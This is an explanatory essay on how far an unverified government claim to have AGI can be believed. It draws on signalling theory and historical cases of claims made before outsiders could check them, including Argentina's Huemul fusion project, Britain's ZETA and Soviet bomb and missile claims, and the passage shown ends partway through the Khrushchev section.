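# Government claims of AGI without evidence: how likely they are and how much to believe them

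## What it means for a government to declare AGI, and why one might

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they intend to build it. If it is as useful as they expect, the first country to have it could gain a good deal of economic and military power, so governments have an interest in being that country and in appearing to be.

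Suppose a head of state says on television, "We have AGI", but the government publishes no test results, lets no foreign scientists use the system and invites no inspectors. A public official statement of this kind is a declaration, whether or not it is true. It is an empty declaration if the country does not have AGI. How likely is an empty declaration, and how much should people believe a declaration when a government makes one?

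Having a capability, claiming to have it, and being able to prove it to a doubter are different things. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had a better army than most of Europe supposed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) recounts how Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not show its strength without fighting, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

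Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's remark that Soviet warship designers heaped missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, in plain view, while American designers put their missiles in silos inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked stronger but were weaker. So even displaying weapons openly does not verify a claim about them, because verification requires a check by someone the claimant does not control.

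### What the word covers

The term "AGI" has been linked to security from the start. METR's *AGI*, a short comparison of definitions by an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces it to a 1997 paper on international security, which described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions left out military uses. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding and hard to apply, because someone has to decide which work counts and how much of it is "most".

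The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a scale that grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers, including learning new skills. The levels for a general system are as follows.

| Level | Name | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
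| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every person |

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" best fits what most people have meant by AGI, and they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Virtuoso". They also class the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". A government with nothing better than a 2023 chatbot could therefore claim to have AGI and cite a respectable paper in support.

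Researchers also disagree about which people to compare a machine with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and compares the two across ten equally weighted abilities. On that scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; both models are now old. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the skill in question. The choice matters a lot, because a system that translates Portuguese better than the median adult may still be worse than the median translator. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to add up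 abilities and no fixed budget of resources.

According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the world reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and has not reached it by others, so OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived started an argument about what the term means. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and the interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year AGI arrived.

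A claimed bomb test either happened at a certain place and time or did not, and if the explosion was large enough, seismometers in other countries recorded it without the testing government's cooperation. Reaching AGI involves no such definite event and produces no comparable signal.

In principle, a false claim of AGI is still easy to refute. Morris and colleagues observe that showing a system is not an AGI at a given level only takes finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, though they allow for occasional failures, since people fail at things too. But doubters can't run this test without access to the system. A government that does grant access can still say that a failed task does not count, or that it has a better version elsewhere. Morris and colleagues also argue, sensibly, that the definition should depend on what a system can do and not on whether anyone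 has deployed it, because legal or safety concerns may hold a capable system back. A government could use that argument to explain why its AGI has had no visible effect on the economy, by saying it is keeping the system in the laboratory for safety reasons.

The same gap hurts an honest government, because a country that really had AGI would have no generally accepted test to prove it. Burnell and colleagues write that the lack of a clear framework "fuels subjective claims". They consider existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) inadequate, with large holes in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. They want tests that developers have never seen, human scores on the same tasks, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

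### Reasons to overstate and reasons to keep quiet

Fearon's explanation of why governments exaggerate their military strength also suggests why one might claim AGI it does not have. Each government has private information about its own strength, and each wants a good bargain as well as peace. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate if a rival who believes the exaggeration will leave it alone or concede something. AGI suits this purpose well because people imagine military uses for it. A smaller power might hope to deter a larger one, and a country going into talks on limits to AI might want something to give up.

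Rivals are only one audience for a declaration of AGI. Holmes lists domestic constituents and allies alongside hostile leaders, and adds that people and societies side with likely winners. An announcement that fails to convince foreign governments can still persuade people at home. It may also bring in money. Musser notes that the idea of AGI has already steered trillions of dollars of investment, and the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". A ministry can use that slogan, as a company can, to seek a bigger budget or attract emigrant researchers back home.

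*Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's study for a Washington defence think tank, describes a more devious motive. A government can reveal something to make competitors spend money on defences against a capability they only half understand. With AGI this could easily backfire, because a frightened rival might spend the money on its own AI.

A head of state who declares AGI may believe the claim. Fearon mentions in a footnote the historian Geoffrey Blainey's complaint that leaders surround themselves with yes-men. Secrecy makes this worse. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how the United States restricts knowledge of its most sensitive weapons programmes so tightly that very few officials have the whole picture. In war games, even classified ones, such weapons can turn up as what one participant called "magic pixie dust". The players learn nothing about them and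 have to trust that they work. A president who hears about a secret AI project from the people who run it is not much better placed. Because AGI is such a loose term, a government can also make a false claim without anyone lying, for example if an engineer means "Emerging" AGI and the minister understands "Virtuoso".

Governments also have strong reasons to keep quiet, and Fearon gives the main ones. States conceal strength when revealing it would make them vulnerable or would spoil a first strike. With AI, vulnerability could mean theft of the model, an attack, or faster work by rivals who now know that AGI is possible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends Fearon's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state gets there. If that is right,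 announcing progress shortly before reaching superintelligence would be especially dangerous. A country that buys its AI chips abroad also has to worry that the seller may stop selling.

Leaders also risk being punished at home if a public claim proves false, and Fearon counts this risk among the things that can make an announcement credible. A cautious forecaster might reasonably give it little weight here, because the penalty comes only if somebody proves the claim false, and a government that never defined AGI can say it meant something else.

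The fear of losing a secret deters only a government that has one. Fear of attack, chip embargoes and embarrassment can also deter a government that would be bluffing, though it may think it can always back down by letting inspectors in. A country's silence is therefore not proof that it lacks AGI.

### When words carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it is equally easy and equally risky for the speaker whether it is true or false. Such a statement can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and it cannot see whether Sally's ability is high or low, which it considers equally likely. It gains 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also gains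 only from a match, she has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco believes her and gives her the job that suits her.

In a second version of the example, only one number changes. The demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance well, so a less able Sally gets 2 from it and 1 from the undemanding job. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and still puts even odds on her being able. The demanding job is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding job 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so Sally gets the undemanding job. If she is able, both of them are worse off.

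An exam would help. Suppose (the figures are invented) that passing it takes effort worth 0.5 to an able Sally and 1.5 to a less able Sally. The able Sally values the demanding job at 2 and the other at 0, so she sits the exam and ends up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The less able Sally would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 she gets by staying away. Because only the able Sally sits the exam, Rayco can infer her ability from her decision to sit it, which it could not do from her words. The exam is a costly signal, meaning an act that is much harder or more expensive for someone who lacks the capability.

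A government that declares AGI without showing evidence is mostly in the position of a job applicant who wants the better job, and so would claim to be qualified, regardless of her ability. Fearon proves a similar result for states. If making an announcement does not itself leave a government worse off, a rival whose response is predictable will respond the same way whatever the announcement says, because every government would make any announcement that won better treatment.

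Game theory may be too harsh on such claims, since Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than it suggests they should. They also show that vague claims can still carry some information where the temptation to exaggerate is modest, so "We are among the leaders in AI" might deserve more credit than "we have AGI". A listener could start with a question they offer, "Why would she want me to think that?" How far a declaration should then move a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier a country with AGI is to make the declaration than a country without it.

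To meet Fearon's condition, a government claiming AGI would have to send a signal that a less capable state might not wish to send. Spending heavily on data centres does not qualify, since a country still chasing AGI would spend just as heavily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into public commitments that tie a government's hands, costs sunk at the outset, costs that fall due later, and costs that the sender can recover over time. Its examples, such as licensing rules and pledges to test models, are better evidence of how a government means to behave than of what its machines can do. Letting sceptics test the system on their own tasks comes closer to meeting the condition, because a government would risk far more by allowing it if the system did not work.

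### Showing without giving away

A government that had built AGI might still refuse to have it tested, possibly for an honest reason. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study "clandestine capabilities", military advantages that stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, the advantage shrank, and the Americans needed years to recover some of it. Green and Long illustrate the dilemma with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a Doomsday Machine to deter attack but don't announce it. A capability that is kept secret deters nobody. If a government claims to have one but offers no proof, the other side can dismiss the claim, as the film's American general does when he calls the machine a trick. If the government proves its claim,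 the other side may find a countermeasure.

Most earlier scholarship concluded that states rarely have much reason to signal these capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that this is too simple for long peacetime rivalries, where political gains matter more. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when the capability can be duplicated, since exposing it then loses less, and when the adversary may be unable to respond.

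Their earlier essay gives an example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. Concealment was the obvious choice because nothing else could replace the programme and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the interception was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

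AGI does not fall clearly on either side. Revealing it gives away less if several countries are close to it, and more if rivals can respond quickly by stealing the model or repairing the software it would attack. But a government can also let an adversary see that the system works while hiding how, as Holmes recommends for weapons and as the Americans seem to have done with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. That looks easier for AI than for a submarine detector, since an AI system can answer a stranger's questions without anyone seeing its design. A few abilities, such as breaking into computers, may be worth hiding altogether. But a government that cites secrecy as its reason for showing nothing, not even the system doing ordinary office work chosen by outsiders, has a weaker excuse than the submarine trackers had.

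Green and Long write about capabilities that exist. Their work explains why a truthful government might claim a capability without proving it, which is also why a bluffing government's refusal to offer proof can look respectable. It is nearly impossible to tell the two apart from the announcement alone, so the record of earlier claims is worth examining. Governments have announced fusion power, bombs, missiles, computer hardware and a vaccine before outsiders could confirm them, and similar episodes have begun to occur with AI. For each one, it is useful to ask who claimed what and in which words, what an outsider could have checked at the time, who did check, how long that took, and what happened in the meantime.

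## Fusion power announced in Argentina in 1951 and Britain in 1958

Nuclear fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms such as hydrogen and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The nuclei repel each other, so a power station would need to heat a gas to many millions of degrees. By early 1951 nobody had produced a large fusion reaction, even in a bomb. On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a laboratory on Huemul, an island in an Andean lake, had achieved controlled fusion.

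### How Richter won Perón's backing

The idea came from Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist who arrived in Argentina in 1948 with the aircraft designer Kurt Tank and his German engineers. According to *Los inicios de la física experimental en la Argentina de Perón (1946-1955)* (Hurtado and Souza, 2019), Richter persuaded Perón that he could get energy from controlled fusion for $6 million. In June 1949 the government decided to build Richter a laboratory near the town of Bariloche. In May 1950 it created a National Atomic Energy Commission, mainly to deal with his requests, with Perón as its director.

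In the letter *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*, Mayo (2004), a physicist who studied in Argentina during Perón's rule, attributes Perón's trust in Richter to a strong inclination to think that any German scientist's project would succeed. Perón gave Richter what Mayo calls a blank cheque and made him his personal representative in the area.

That is probably part of it, but Hurtado and Souza describe a government that had already fallen out with the country's scientists. When 150 academics and intellectuals signed a manifesto for democracy in 1943, the military government that preceded Perón's dismissed them from their public posts. Enrique Gaviola, the country's leading physicist, tried to repair relations in 1946 by proposing a civilian research commission. Then in February 1947 the American magazine New Republic claimed that Argentina was working on atomic weapons, partly because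 the country had invited the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. Hurtado and Souza think the controversy helped push the government towards a secret project outside the universities.

Even so, in August 1950 Gaviola wrote to the commission's secretary, a colonel and friend of Perón's, offering to serve the commission as a scientific adviser. He seems to have received no answer.

### The announcement and the doubters

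Perón made his announcement at the presidential palace, with Richter beside him, in a national radio broadcast. He said that on 16 February the pilot plant on Huemul had carried out "thermonuclear reactions" under controlled conditions and "on a technical scale". (The Associated Press translated "reactions" as "experiments", which is a much weaker claim.) In a longer statement, reprinted in the January 1953 *Physics Today* news item *End of a Project*, he said that copying the foreign method of splitting uranium would have needed an enormous investment, and that Argentina had instead risked trying a new system and the risk had paid off. He promised energy in half-litre bottles, like milk.

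He gave no temperature and no energy output, and no scientific paper followed. TIME's *The Americas* (1951) reported that officials barred the foreign press from the event. Richter did answer a few questions from reporters. He said that his method was far superior to the American one, that he could make the explosion bigger or smaller as he liked, and that people at Bariloche, six and a half miles away, could not hear it.

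Physicists abroad did not believe Argentina's claim. Ralph Lapp, a former research official with the US Navy, said of the material Richter was supposed to be using, "It's baloney." A physicist at the US Atomic Energy Commission called the statement "an interesting series of words" that meant nothing to him. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, also doubted the claim. According to a 1989 article in the Deseret News, physicists were skeptical because the jump from what they then knew about fusion to a working power plant was too great to be credible.

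None of these people had seen the device. They relied on a prior, the probability they gave to the claim before hearing the announcement, and the announcement contained nothing that should have changed it much. They reached the right conclusion within days. Perón replied that he was not interested in what the United States or any other country thought.

TIME suspected a political motive, because the foreign ministers of 21 American republics were about to meet in Washington and the announcement distracted them from Perón's closure of the newspaper La Prensa. The timing may well have been deliberate, but Perón could still have believed the claim.

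### The inspection of 1952

By July 1952, more than a year after the announcement, the project had produced no power. The New York Times reported that month that Perón was still promising an atomic power plant within eighteen months to two years. By then the commission's secretary had heard unfavourable opinions from two Argentine physicists, Teófilo Isnardi and José Collo, and his advisers persuaded Perón to have Richter's results checked. Two panels examined the project. José Balseiro, a physicist working in Manchester, came home at the government's request to join the second, which visited the island in early September.

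Balseiro, who handled the theory, made order-of-magnitude calculations, which are accurate to about a factor of ten. They showed that the method could not work. The central point in Mayo's account of the panel is that the temperature Richter reached was far below what a thermonuclear reaction needs. An electric arc typically reaches thousands or tens of thousands of degrees and fusion needs millions, so very precise measurements are not needed to see the gap.

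Calculations alone would not have explained why Richter's instruments responded. When he fed hydrogen into an electric arc, a Geiger counter, which normally clicks when radiation passes through it, clicked faster. Mario Bancora, an electrical engineer, watched Richter demonstrate the equipment in full operation and worked out why. Luzuriaga (2005) translated the end of his report in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, and Bancora's argument is as follows.

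1. The device was a "singing arc", which the British engineer William Duddell had discovered about fifty years earlier. In most conductors a larger current needs a larger voltage, but in an arc the voltage falls as the current rises. If the arc is connected to a suitable circuit, this effect cancels the circuit's losses, and the current oscillates without dying away.
2. At low frequencies people can hear the oscillation. At higher ones they can't, and this explained the ultrasound that Richter had reported.
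3. A magnetic field and some hydrogen to cool the arc push the frequency up to about 300,000 cycles a second. The radio pioneer Valdemar Poulsen had used exactly this arrangement to send signals more than 500 kilometres.
4. Such an arc gives off ultraviolet light and strong electromagnetic disturbances, and these set off Geiger counters. Hydrogen increased the count only because it raised the frequency.

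Bancora then built the arrangement in his own laboratory. He saw the same oscillations on his screen, and a Geiger counter 1.5 metres from the arc responded in the same way. He concluded, with deep regret, that Richter's claim had "no serious scientific content".

If hydrogen nuclei had been fusing, adding hydrogen would have raised the count, and the count did rise in Richter's experiment. But a well-understood radio transmitter gave the same readings, so they were not evidence of fusion. Luzuriaga, a physicist at Bariloche, notes that, according to the standard Argentine history, Richter did no follow-up experiments.

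A minister asked the German physicist Richard Gans and a colleague for another opinion. Their opinion, delivered on 20 October, was also negative. The government cancelled the project on 22 November 1952, twenty months after the announcement. Early in December the New York Times reported that all 300 workers had lost their jobs and that the government had arrested Richter, though officials did not confirm this.

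Once competent people could see the machine, they settled the matter in about three months. Nearly all the delay came before that, and Luzuriaga blames it on the project's secrecy and the physicists' politically motivated distrust of the government. Perón, in turn, was reluctant to consult scientists who opposed him. At a physics meeting in September 1951, Gaviola publicly criticised the state of the universities, and the theorist Guido Beck announced that he was leaving for Brazil. Perón could easily dismiss anything such people said about Richter as political. Mayo thinks the affair would never have happened if the government had asked qualified local scientists at the start, and he is probably right, given how quickly Bancora and Balseiro settled it.

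### What it cost

Mayo writes that Richter "burned" at least $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, citing *Leopoldo Máximo Falicov* (Cardona, Cohen and Louie, 2003), a memoir of an Argentine-born physicist. Other accounts give the same $300 million in 2003 dollars, which is about a seventh as much, because American prices rose about sevenfold in between.

The 1950s reading is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean that Richter spent fifty times what he had asked for. The official investigation after Perón's fall put the cost at 62.5 million pesos, or roughly $4 million to $13 million at the various exchange rates of the early 1950s. The people it worked for had no reason to understate the cost. Even the 1,000 million pesos that some people mentioned, a figure Hurtado and Souza call fanciful, would have been at most about $200 million.

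The $300 million is more plausibly in 2003 dollars. That fits with *Proyecto Huemul*, a short history by the international fusion project ITER, which estimates close to €250 million in today's money. But the official peso figure converts to only about $30 million to $90 million in 2003 prices, so even in 2003 dollars $300 million is too high unless the investigators missed most of the spending.

### A president deceived

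Hurtado and Souza write that the 1952 panels judged Richter's work a fraud. Luzuriaga thinks Richter was deluded, and points out that nobody had questioned his early results. The physicist Friedwardt Winterberg defended Richter in 2003, arguing that some of his ideas for heating gas with sound waves were new and that his work was not far from what Americans were doing at the time. Bancora's experiment showed that Richter did not have fusion, but it does not settle whether he was honest.

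Perón himself probably believed the claim. He paid for a laboratory with a concrete bunker 40 feet high and founded a state commission to serve it. Richter later recalled that Perón also dropped a plan to expand the main electricity supply of Buenos Aires because he expected fusion power. He would hardly have done that if he knew the claim was empty. Perón was misled before he made a false claim himself, as were the Chinese officials who later paid for a fraudulent computer chip called Hanxin.

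Perón relied on the man who ran the project to tell him whether the machine worked, so his heavy spending and his promise of a power plant by a set date showed only what he believed. No competent person who was free to reject the claim examined the machine before 1952. A forecaster judging any declaration, including one of AGI, would learn more from knowing whether such a person had examined the system than from the government's spending or promises.

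American physicists rightly dismissed the Argentine claim, but it helped start an American fusion programme. According to ITER's history, Lyman Spitzer, a 36-year-old astrophysicist attached to the American hydrogen bomb programme, heard the news in a telephone call from his father. He thought about it for days while skiing in Colorado and came up with the idea of holding the hot gas in a magnetic field. He took the proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission, and his first machine, the stellarator, was ready for experiments in autumn 1953.

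### Britain's ZETA

Seven years after Perón's announcement, a much better laboratory, the British government's atomic research centre at Harwell, made a similar mistake with a fusion machine called ZETA (Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly). ZETA passed a very large electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, inside a doughnut-shaped metal tube. The current squeezed the gas away from the walls and heated it.

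ZETA started up in August 1957, and by the end of the month it was producing about a million neutrons with each pulse. Physicists expect neutrons when deuterium fuses. Light from the gas suggested a temperature of one to five million degrees, and the neutron count expected in theory at that temperature was within a factor of two of the one observed. Unlike Richter, the team had two separate measurements that agreed.

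News of the results leaked, and a minister told Parliament about them in November. On 24 January 1958 Harwell's director, the Nobel laureate Sir John Cockcroft, spoke to 400 reporters. In his prepared remarks, he said that electric fields in an unstable current could also produce neutrons, and that nobody had yet proved that the neutrons detected at Harwell came from heat. The reporters kept pressing him, and he eventually said he was 90 percent certain that they came from fusion. The next day's headlines did not mention his remaining doubt.

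The error was about how the neutrons arose. Two deuterium nuclei can react whenever they collide fast enough. Physicists had been causing such reactions with particle accelerators since 1934, but this method is no use for power because accelerating the particles takes far more energy than the few that react give back. A power station needs the whole gas to be hot enough for ordinary random collisions to cause the reactions. In ZETA, small instabilities created strong electric fields that accelerated a minority of the particles, and these produced the neutrons. The gas as a whole was much cooler than researchers had inferred from its light.

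Basil Rose, who worked on another project in the same hangar, showed this in February and March. He used a cloud chamber, a detector in which particles leave visible tracks, to measure the neutrons' directions. Neutrons from a hot gas should fly out evenly in all directions, but more of these flew in one direction, and that direction reversed when the operators reversed the current. Cockcroft withdrew the claim on 16 May, sixteen weeks after the press conference.

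Openness was a large part of why the British error came to light in sixteen weeks, while the Argentine one took twenty months. The Harwell team published its measurements in Nature the day after the press conference, in *Controlled release of thermonuclear energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958), and a Soviet journal printed a Russian translation the same year. American results from similar machines came out alongside the Nature paper, so anyone could compare them. Soviet physicists had already described in a 1956 lecture at Harwell the kind of neutrons that misled the team. Rose could also bring his own instrument to the machine, which nobody could have done on Huemul until Perón sent the panels.

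But openness did not prevent the mistake. An American team that included Spitzer visited ZETA before the announcement and thought the neutrons probably came from fusion. Spitzer calculated only after going home that the machine could not have heated the gas so fast, and hardly anyone listened to him in January. The Harwell physicists were also more competent than Richter and wanted to find their error, so the comparison doesn't show what effect publishing had.

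Fusion researchers remembered the episode when Soviet scientists reported in 1968 that their own doughnut-shaped machine, the tokamak, had reached about ten million degrees. Spitzer was again sceptical. Despite the Cold War, Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature with its own laser equipment. In November 1969 the British published measurements that confirmed the Soviet claim, and laboratories around the world started building tokamaks.

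## Soviet claims about atomic bombs and missiles, 1947 to 1961

Soviet physicists let a British team measure their tokamak, but the Soviet government had not given foreigners similar access to its weapons. In the first fifteen years of the Cold War, foreigners had to check Soviet claims about bombs and missiles from a distance, using air filters, spies, aircraft and eventually satellites. Sometimes this took days, and once it took more than two and a half years.

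### Molotov's secret and the bomb of 1949

On 6 November 1947, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave a speech in Moscow for the thirtieth anniversary of the revolution. He mocked Americans for putting their faith in the secret of the bomb and said that "this secret has long ceased to exist".

Molotov did not say that the Soviet Union had a bomb, and people disagreed about what he meant. The American ambassador reported his statement as a boast in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1947). American editors gave it huge headlines, though Time's *To Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that American scientists had been saying much the same for two years. A British minister found it too vague for comment, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand. Asked whether Molotov's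 statement meant that Russia had a bomb, Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief Soviet delegate to the United Nations, grinned and replied, "Probably so."

Molotov's statement was literally true. Soviet spies in the wartime American project had passed on so much that the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). But he let people infer that the Soviet Union already had a bomb, when in November 1947 it had only the secret. It would not have a bomb for almost 22 months.

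The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, explains that Soviet leaders wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. They did not know that the Americans could detect a test.

A bomb exploded in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris, which the wind can carry across an ocean. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, told the air force to look for such signs, and by spring 1949 it had a basic detection network running. On 3 September a weather plane with special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactive traces on the filters. This was the network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so nobody took this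 one as proof of a bomb test.

More planes went up to collect samples. The Americans warned the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft found debris too. The US Navy found debris in rainwater. The contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed the samples separately. The radioactive products of fission decay at known rates, so their proportions show roughly how old they are. The air force's experts concluded that somebody had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

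On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R.", but gave neither the date nor the method. According to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held*, the Soviet news agency TASS replied that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting work, and reminded them of Molotov's speech. TASS claimed that the Soviet Union had had the bomb since 1947. American officials quoted in Papers Past's *How Long Has Soviet Had Atom Bomb?* rightly doubted this and suspected propaganda.

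In 1947 the Soviet government implied that it had an atomic bomb, but it did not have one until 1949. It kept quiet about its first test that year, and after Truman revealed the test, it repeated the false 1947 claim instead of admitting to it. Anyone who relied on Soviet statements would have believed that Moscow had a bomb nearly two years early, and would not have noticed when it got one.

### How the CIA got the date wrong

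American analysts did not believe Molotov's hint, but their own forecasts were poor. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them through the records of the CIA office responsible. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr found that they repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Steury writes that the projections became more precise but less accurate.

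The armed services did no better as a group. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the navy expected a Soviet bomb in 1965, the army in 1960 and the air force by 1952.

The CIA's analysts made two main mistakes. They assumed that the Soviet programme would follow the American timetable, which ignored the help the Soviets got from spies and from knowing that a bomb could work. They also believed, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, gave them good reason to doubt this. The plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments could support production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, decided that the Soviets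 could not have that much ore, and kept their forecast.

The sceptics were right to doubt Molotov, but some of them doubted him partly because they underestimated the Soviet Union. An analyst who knows that a government is bluffing today still knows little about how soon its claim will come true.

### Malenkov's hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to set off fusion. In November 1952 the United States tested the first device of the modern type, called Mike. It released the energy of more than ten million tons of TNT, but at about 80 tons it was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. Georgy Malenkov became Soviet premier after Stalin's death in March 1953. On 8 August, before the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, he told the Supreme Soviet that the United States "has no monopoly in the production of the hydrogen bomb".

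The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) for the next day carried a short assessment by the government's atomic intelligence committee. The committee had detected no such explosion up to 3.30 the previous afternoon, and would not consider that a militarily significant weapon existed until it detected one. It had no evidence that the Soviets were giving the work high priority, but thought they were capable of a test "at any time". It concluded that Malenkov's statement might be pure propaganda, or that real progress short of a test might have prompted it.

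The second explanation was correct, and the Soviets tested the device four days after the speech. The committee's answer still looks very good because it separated what the Soviets could probably do from what they had shown, and named the event that would settle the question. The CIA thought Malenkov probably wanted to show that the new government was not weak after the recent purge of the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and unrest in the satellite states. He would have had the same reason to make a false claim.

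According to a press comment in the files of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, a radioactive cloud takes some days to circle the earth and analysis probably takes two weeks or more, so people would soon learn whether Malenkov was lying. On 20 August the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission confirmed that a test on 12 August had involved both fission and fusion, according to a comparison of official statements held by ICAAD, a human rights group. The newspaper Pravda also announced the test on 20 August.

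In September four physicists, including Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, reported from the debris that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium, not plutonium, and had produced "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". They judged that its design differed from Mike's. In Mike an atomic bomb compressed a separate capsule of fusion fuel, and designers could make such a weapon almost as powerful as they liked. The Soviet device was a single ball with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel that ordinary explosives compressed. Its explosion equalled 400,000 tons of TNT, about twenty times the Nagasaki bomb, but only about a fifth of the energy came from fusion.

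American experts have often said since then that this was not a true hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist think these experts have a technical point, because the design was hard to enlarge, but that politics also influenced them. The physicist Edward Teller and others had complained that opponents of the hydrogen bomb had held back the American programme, and a Soviet lead would have proved Teller's side right. The share of the yield that came from fusion is a weak argument against calling it a hydrogen bomb, since Mike's share was about the same. The Soviet bomb was also small enough for an aircraft to carry. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, saw no reason not to call it a hydrogen bomb.

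Malenkov's claim was therefore close to true, although he made it before he could have known that the device would work, and "production" was an exaggeration. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a two-stage bomb like the American ones, which ended the argument about whether they could build one. Debris from the earlier device had settled the physical questions within weeks, but people with a stake in the answer kept arguing over the term "hydrogen bomb", and they could argue more easily over "AGI".

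### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 TASS announced that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to another continent. On 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real and came before any American equivalent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then claimed much more.

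That November he told an American reporter that nobody could stop Soviet missiles. If the United States doubted it, he said, the two countries could hold a peaceful rocket contest, "just like a rifle-shooting match", as Time's *Shooting Match* reported. The Soviets might well have won, but the contest would have verified only that a rocket could fly. It would not have shown how many more were ready to fire, which mattered more in a war.

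On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev falsely claimed, "We have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles," adding that this was not a threat but a description of "the real situation". He also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In mid-1960 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

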